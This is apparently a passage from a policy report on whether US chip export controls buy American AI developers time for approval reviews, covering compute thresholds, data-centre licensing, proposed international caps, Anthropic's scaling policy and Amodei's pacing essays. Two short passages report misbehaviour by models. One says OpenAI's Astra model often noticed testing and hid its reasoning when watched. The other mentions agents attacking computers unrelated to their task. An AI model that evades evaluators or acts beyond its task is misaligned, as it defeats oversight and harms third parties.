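Applying the approval requirement to every American developer would add three or four months to the time available for a review. That is at least as much as the United States would gain by ending all chip smuggling (about three months) or all foreign rentals to Chinese developers (at most 2.7 months). The comparison is rough because some of the figures come from release dates and others from a formula, but a developer that needs approval may gain more from a domestic law that covers its competitors than from stricter export controls.

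The November 2026 rule exempts US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so an unconstrained American developer can build a cluster in Malaysia without the license that a Malaysian developer needs. President Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the outcome unclear.

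### Allied and Gulf states

The United States has more influence over developers in third countries because most of them need American chips. It has mostly used this influence to stop chips from reaching China, not to slow the developers themselves. A French or Japanese company faces no special limit on how much compute it can buy.

The United Arab Emirates is an intermediate case. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 moved the country into a more trusted export category but limited advanced chips to approved entities, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS cited the UAE's defense partnership with the United States and the UAE's promises to protect American technology. The November rule added a license requirement for the UAE, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities (Holland & Knight).

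If the US government approved buyers one by one, it could attach other conditions, such as requiring a Gulf developer to submit its models to the same review as American ones. But the reasons BIS gave for the July rule concern security and diversion, so a buyer that satisfies BIS on both could still be an unconstrained competitor. If the United States and China both slowed down, chips sold to such buyers could make the two-year estimate in the table too long.

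### Reporting duties above a compute threshold

A training-compute threshold applies to large models wherever their developers are based. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. American and Chinese companies have the same duties if they offer such a model in the EU.

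In the United States, the federal duty to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses the same threshold and requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report critical incidents. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced systems through a government evaluation program before deploying them. MIRI's governance team welcomed the bill in November 2025 as "an exciting step".

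The EU and California laws do not make a developer wait for approval, so a company that obeys both can still be an unconstrained competitor. Reports can help a government decide how long a review can safely take by showing how many developers are close to the frontier, but the government would need another rule to slow those developers down.

Thresholds also miss efficient models. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with just under the EU threshold of compute, yet the model scored 149.7 on the ECI, almost level with GPT-5. Post-training may have pushed V4-Pro over the threshold, but its successor could be better with less compute. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, as with the limits in the chip rules.

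### Licensing and inspecting data centers

A government could instead license data centers. Operators above a certain size would need a license to run, which could require them to report large training runs or wait for a regulator's approval before starting them. Such a law would make every domestic competitor that trains in a large data center an approval-bound developer.

Large data centers are easy to find, but what their chips are doing is harder to tell, since the same cluster can train a model one month and run models for customers the next. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access, then replace some of the inspections with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. Another method limits the speed of the links between chips, because large training runs need faster links than most inference does. In July 2026, MIRI published a project on making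 this method more reliable.

Licensing of this kind is still a proposal. The November 2026 rule comes closest, but it covers only foreign data centers and depends on the customer's nationality. An American company could avoid a purely domestic licensing law by training in Malaysia, so the law would also have to cover American companies' foreign data centers.

### An international cap on training

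MIRI's proposed agreement would go much further. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives three limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report the run, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

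Under the agreement, training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and an international technical body could pause a run that alarmed it. Runs above a higher maximum would be prohibited, even for models well behind the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, took more than three times that maximum. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute. The agreement is therefore designed to stop frontier development, not to let a developer bound by approval requirements stay ahead.

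Its system for tracking chips could also support a rule with higher limits. Signatories would locate existing AI chips, monitor the factories that make new ones and move any cluster larger than 16 H100e into a supervised facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape supervision could not easily break the main prohibition. The 758 H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad without triggering the November rule would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days.

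Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar system, in which chip holders report how much computation they perform, first to a national agency and later to an international one. The international agency could lower the legal limit on computation as algorithms improved. In both proposals, export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that refused to join, so the controls would target unconstrained competitors in general.

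Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap too. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the largest cluster allowed without supervision would have to shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years. Sudden advances would be worse, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of progress. The agreement would therefore also ban some AI research. They admit that such a ban is "normally a bad idea" but think it could be enforced because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research.

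A country could also cheat or leave. Withdrawal would require 12 months' notice, during which the other countries could try to prevent the departing country from continuing. But the agreement lets countries keep their chips, so a country that openly broke the agreement could start a large run quickly. A 100-day run might finish before sanctions had much effect, which is why the agreement also permits cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort.

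No government has adopted a cap like this. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft by Andrea Miotti and a coauthor, also remained a proposal. Scher and colleagues still see no political will for their agreement in the conference version they published in July 2026. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips at home and notifying the other country before a major training run. Those steps would give both governments a better idea of how close their rivals were, but would not bind any developer.

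### When compute moves from training to inference

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer before answering, which takes more inference but no more training. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this could undermine rules based on training compute, because a developer could stay under the threshold and make up the lost performance with more inference.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses test results to examine how far extra inference can replace training compute. It estimates that a developer can cut training compute by a factor of 10 by using about 25 times as much inference. On one set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens,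 so the extra inference required may be less than the paper estimates. But the gains from more inference eventually stopped, and models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget.

Thresholds therefore still limit a company that serves millions of users, because it would have to pay 14 to 25 times as much for each answer. They offer less protection against someone who needs a dangerous answer only once. For example, a hacker looking for a single security hole might be willing to pay 25 times the usual price.

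Developers can also use long reasoning to create training data. A model works on problems at length, the developer keeps the best answers, and a new model of the same size learns to produce them more quickly. Repeating this could make models steadily better without a large pre-training run. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running one group of tests at a given level of performance had been falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such data much cheaper, but he could not observe whether developers were repeating the process. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning also goes into generating attempts, and a threshold that counts only the updates to the model would leave that compute out.

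Rules that count chips are less vulnerable than rules that count training operations, because inference needs chips too. But inference does not need them all in one place, so the size of a data center would reveal less about what a developer can do.

### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that connect several of their own data centers from volunteers and small firms that pool computers over the internet. The large companies are easier to regulate. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would still be enormous, and a licensing rule could count connected sites together, as the November rule already does. Epoch AI also expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers before they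 spread training across distant sites.

Training over the internet is harder to regulate because there may be no large site to inspect. Ordinary connections are far too slow for the usual method, in which computers exchange results after every step. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years at typical home upload speeds. Newer methods let each computer work alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary.

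The largest decentralized training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. One of the resulting models, INTELLECT-1, would score about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), far below any recent frontier model. The compute used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years.

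Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training networks will reach the frontier this decade. The techniques could probably work at frontier scale, but the organizers would have to attract enough computers. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, was fast enough at its peak to complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and a similar investment in shared AI training would be enough for a frontier run. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Splitting a run among thousands of participants also wastes some of the compute.

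A small group training over the internet is therefore unlikely to overtake an approval-bound developer at the frontier, but it could much more easily exceed a low cap on training compute. The largest active network Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was fast enough to reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days. If each participant had fewer than 16 H100s, the rule on supervised facilities would not apply to any of them. MIRI's agreement would restrict research on decentralized training to close this gap, but developers have already published many of the methods.

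## Whether a protected lead is used for slower, approved development

Chip controls can give a developer extra months, but the developer chooses whether to use them to test its model for longer or to train a stronger one. Since 2023, the best American models have led the best Chinese ones by about seven months on average. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, but for weeks rather than months.

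### Promises that depend on a lead

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, older versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers weren't keeping similar commitments, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped make the later change.

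Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic revised the policy in April, mostly to clarify it, as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). The first two rows below are commitments from that revision, and the third is the case they don't cover.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
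|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Yes, until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor is close and lacks such measures | No, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

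An unconstrained competitor can easily create the third situation. Anthropic promises nothing in that situation, reasoning that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The policy doesn't distinguish competitors by country, so a long lead over Chinese developers doesn't trigger the first commitment if OpenAI or Google DeepMind is about to build a similar model. Anthropic may rarely have the "clear evidence" of a lead that the commitment requires, because two American rivals overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro within ten weeks. The appendix leaves Anthropic to judge whether it has a significant lead and doesn't specify how many months count as one. The commitment also doesn't require Anthropic to get outside approval before it proceeds.

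Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example of doubling, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If a follower sped up in the same proportion, its growth would rise from sixfold to 36-fold a year. A tenfold compute advantage would then give a lead of about 8 months instead of 15, so Anthropic might be able to wait only half as long as it expected.

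OpenAI's caution also depends on its rivals. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

### "An extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that developers must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He wrote that spending "an extra year or two" on making models safer before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models, but more slowly.

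The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The article opposes the letter, arguing that nobody could verify China's compliance, so the agreement would slow only the United States.

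Amodei would address that worry by keeping China short of chips. In his essay, he asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

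The present lead is too short for the slowdown he wants. If American developers fell a year behind their previous schedule while Chinese developers kept to theirs, a seven-month American lead would become a five-month deficit. Anthropic believes that stopping export control evasion and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. American developers would have to use up almost all of that lead, because the slowdown would last about as long.

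But Chinese developers might not keep their schedule, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It starts from an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. (The lead-time formula gives 19 months at g = 6.) The institute thinks distillation removes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk adds that followers can also buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others have paid to test.

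If American developers only delayed the release of finished models, the real gap might not shrink, because copying would also start later. Limiting compute would reduce the lead more. By the formula, halving a sixteenfold compute advantage would cut the lead from 19 months to 14. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own without losing its lead.

That conclusion supports a law that binds every American developer, but not a pause by one company, because other American companies would still release models that Chinese developers could copy. The estimate of what distillation contributes also relies on little evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

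Amodei's first step is for companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess models, but he doesn't describe giving them the power to stop a training run. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that the companies have given evaluators some access but not the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

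In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His proposed law could make American developers slow down together.

### What developers have done with the lead they have

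OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to improve security and run more safety tests. A three-week pause would use about a tenth of a seven-month lead over Chinese developers but, by the lead-time formula, all of the lead OpenAI had over Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. American competition is therefore a more likely reason the pause was short than Chinese competition.

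According to Rodriguez, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't judge the model's safety, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez wants AI development to slow down and tells this story to support that view. But if her account is right, an outside evaluator with a veto might have delayed Astra's release for much longer.

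Developers also keep their strongest models internal for months before release, which ChinaTalk estimates adds about two months to the measured American lead. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so the delay is good evidence of caution only if development slows as well.

The US government has stopped a release more abruptly than any company has. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went on sale on a Tuesday in June 2026 and was offline by that Friday. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, BIS had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to the model, apparently because there was a way to bypass its safeguards. An export control can therefore delay an American developer directly, even though the chip rules don't. But the letter applied only to Anthropic, so its American competitors were free to continue.

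Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, while thezvi considers its record mixed. Neither claim shows what Anthropic would do with an extra six months.

Many officials and executives want the lead for something other than slower, approved development. Rodriguez reports in *China’s AI runs on American chips* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. Someone who believes that has little reason to wait, however long the lead is.

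Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the industry has cited competition with China to argue for lighter regulation, export controls and military contracts. Anthropic instead uses export controls to argue for regulation. Amodei wrote that the real risk to American leadership is selling chips to China, not a state law that applies only to the largest companies. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under US control that could let China close the gap.

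A longer lead might therefore help a legislature pass an approval law by making the delay look acceptable. There is much less reason to expect companies to wait longer without such a law. Their lead over China would already cover several months of review, but they still compete with each other.

### Do controls make joint limits harder to agree?

If the United States and China both accepted limits on AI, a developer that must wait for approval would depend less on having a lead. Critics think chip controls make such an agreement less likely. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy observer, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation in slowing AI down while asking Washington to widen its lead. Both reactions are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private.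 Stan notes that the ministry treated one executive's essay as though it were White House policy, which suggests its response was partly rhetorical.

Falcucci's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. Falcucci admits that the study did not cover the leaders who would negotiate. He accepts that export controls may be justified, and objects mainly to putting them first in an appeal for cooperation.

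The New Indian Express bases a more specific argument on a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it expects a catastrophe to do more harm, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence of danger with Beijing would then do more to bring about an agreement than another chip restriction. But a chip shortage could still slow the sprint, which would help a developer that is waiting for approval.

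Supporters of the controls reply that a rival has more reason to negotiate if it expects to lose the race, and that a country that gives up its advantage before the talks has nothing left to trade. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because his concern was a race between equally matched countries. Anthropic likewise expects a large lead to help it engage Chinese experts on safety.

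Recent diplomacy fits both views. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, almost four years after the chip controls began, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The controls didn't prevent talks, though a hotline is a much smaller step than a limit on training. Washington had also approved large sales of H200s by then, so concessions may have helped as much as pressure. BIS issued its remote access rule in the week of Trump's November meeting with Xi, while an AI dialogue was under way. It is too early to tell whether the rule gave Beijing a reason to bargain or to walk away.

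The leverage may be smaller than supporters hope. Beijing has kept most of the H200s out to protect its own chip industry, so it would not value an offer of more H200s much, though it might value newer chips. China also has leverage, since it can restrict rare earth exports, and NDTV points out that American data centers rely on many Chinese components.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and better algorithms have already undermined the controls, and predicts that the controls alone will "largely fail" to slow Chinese AI. That prediction is too strong if they delay Chinese developers by several months, as the compute estimates suggest. But a restriction that a rival can partly work around is less useful in a negotiation. Chatham House would add limits on training compute and on who can use advanced models through the cloud,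 with allies applying the same rules.

### The Cold War comparison

Technology controls and arms control can exist together. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on technology exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. During that period, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963 and to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

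It is hard to show that CoCom's export controls helped produce the 1972 nuclear arms agreement. By then the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based long-range missiles, so the two sides negotiated as near equals. This is some evidence against the idea that a rival negotiates when it is far behind. However, CoCom restricted a wide range of goods, and nuclear negotiations had many other causes, so the comparison can't establish what effect chip controls have.

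The computing part of the comparison is also out of date. Chatham House accepts that chip restrictions made sense in the Cold War, when hardware almost entirely determined computing power. Soviet laboratories also couldn't rent American computers in a third country, as developers facing export controls can now do in Malaysia.

Cold War arms control was also easier to verify than a limit on AI would be. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance, and that satellites could count the missiles covered by SALT. Amodei offers SALT as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself, but nobody can measure that speed from outside a data center. A shortage of chips might persuade a rival to negotiate a limit, but it wouldn't solve the problem of verifying one.

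### Controls that keep changing

An approval law might last for decades. The US government made six major decisions to tighten or loosen its chip rules in less than two years:

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 needs a license | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump administration drops the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
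| July 2025 | Trump administration promises H20 licenses | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump administration opens the way for H200 sales | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access | Tighter |

The rules changed at least once in most six-month periods between the first and last of these decisions. A regulator starting a six-month review therefore could not assume the rules would be the same when it finished.

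Some of the changes were part of a wider bargain. Trump announced the H200 sales after a summit with Xi. NDTV reports that a truce with Beijing secured rare earths in return for lower tariffs, and that Washington has since had to avoid provoking new restrictions on rare earths. Safety reviewers would have no say in such a bargain, even if it shortened the time they could safely take. Amodei's objection to the H200 decision in January 2026 didn't stop the sales. He compared the decision to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview reported by Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

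Chatham House says inconsistent American policy has also made planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, allies that help enforce the controls. If those governments expect Washington to trade a restriction away, they have less reason to impose its cost on their own companies.

If the United States allowed more chip sales to competitors, a developer that must wait for approval would have some warning before the chips arrived. The United States opened the way for H200 sales to China in January, but the first chips entered the mainland only in August. The developer would have much less warning if competitors rented chips, because an operator can restore a customer's access as soon as the rules allow it.

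Legislation would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule. Amodei and thezvi both support three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, including the Chip Security Act. But a statute could still allow licenses, and a later Congress could repeal it.

Developers can change their promises even faster. Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve changes after consulting the trust that oversees the company's mission, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.
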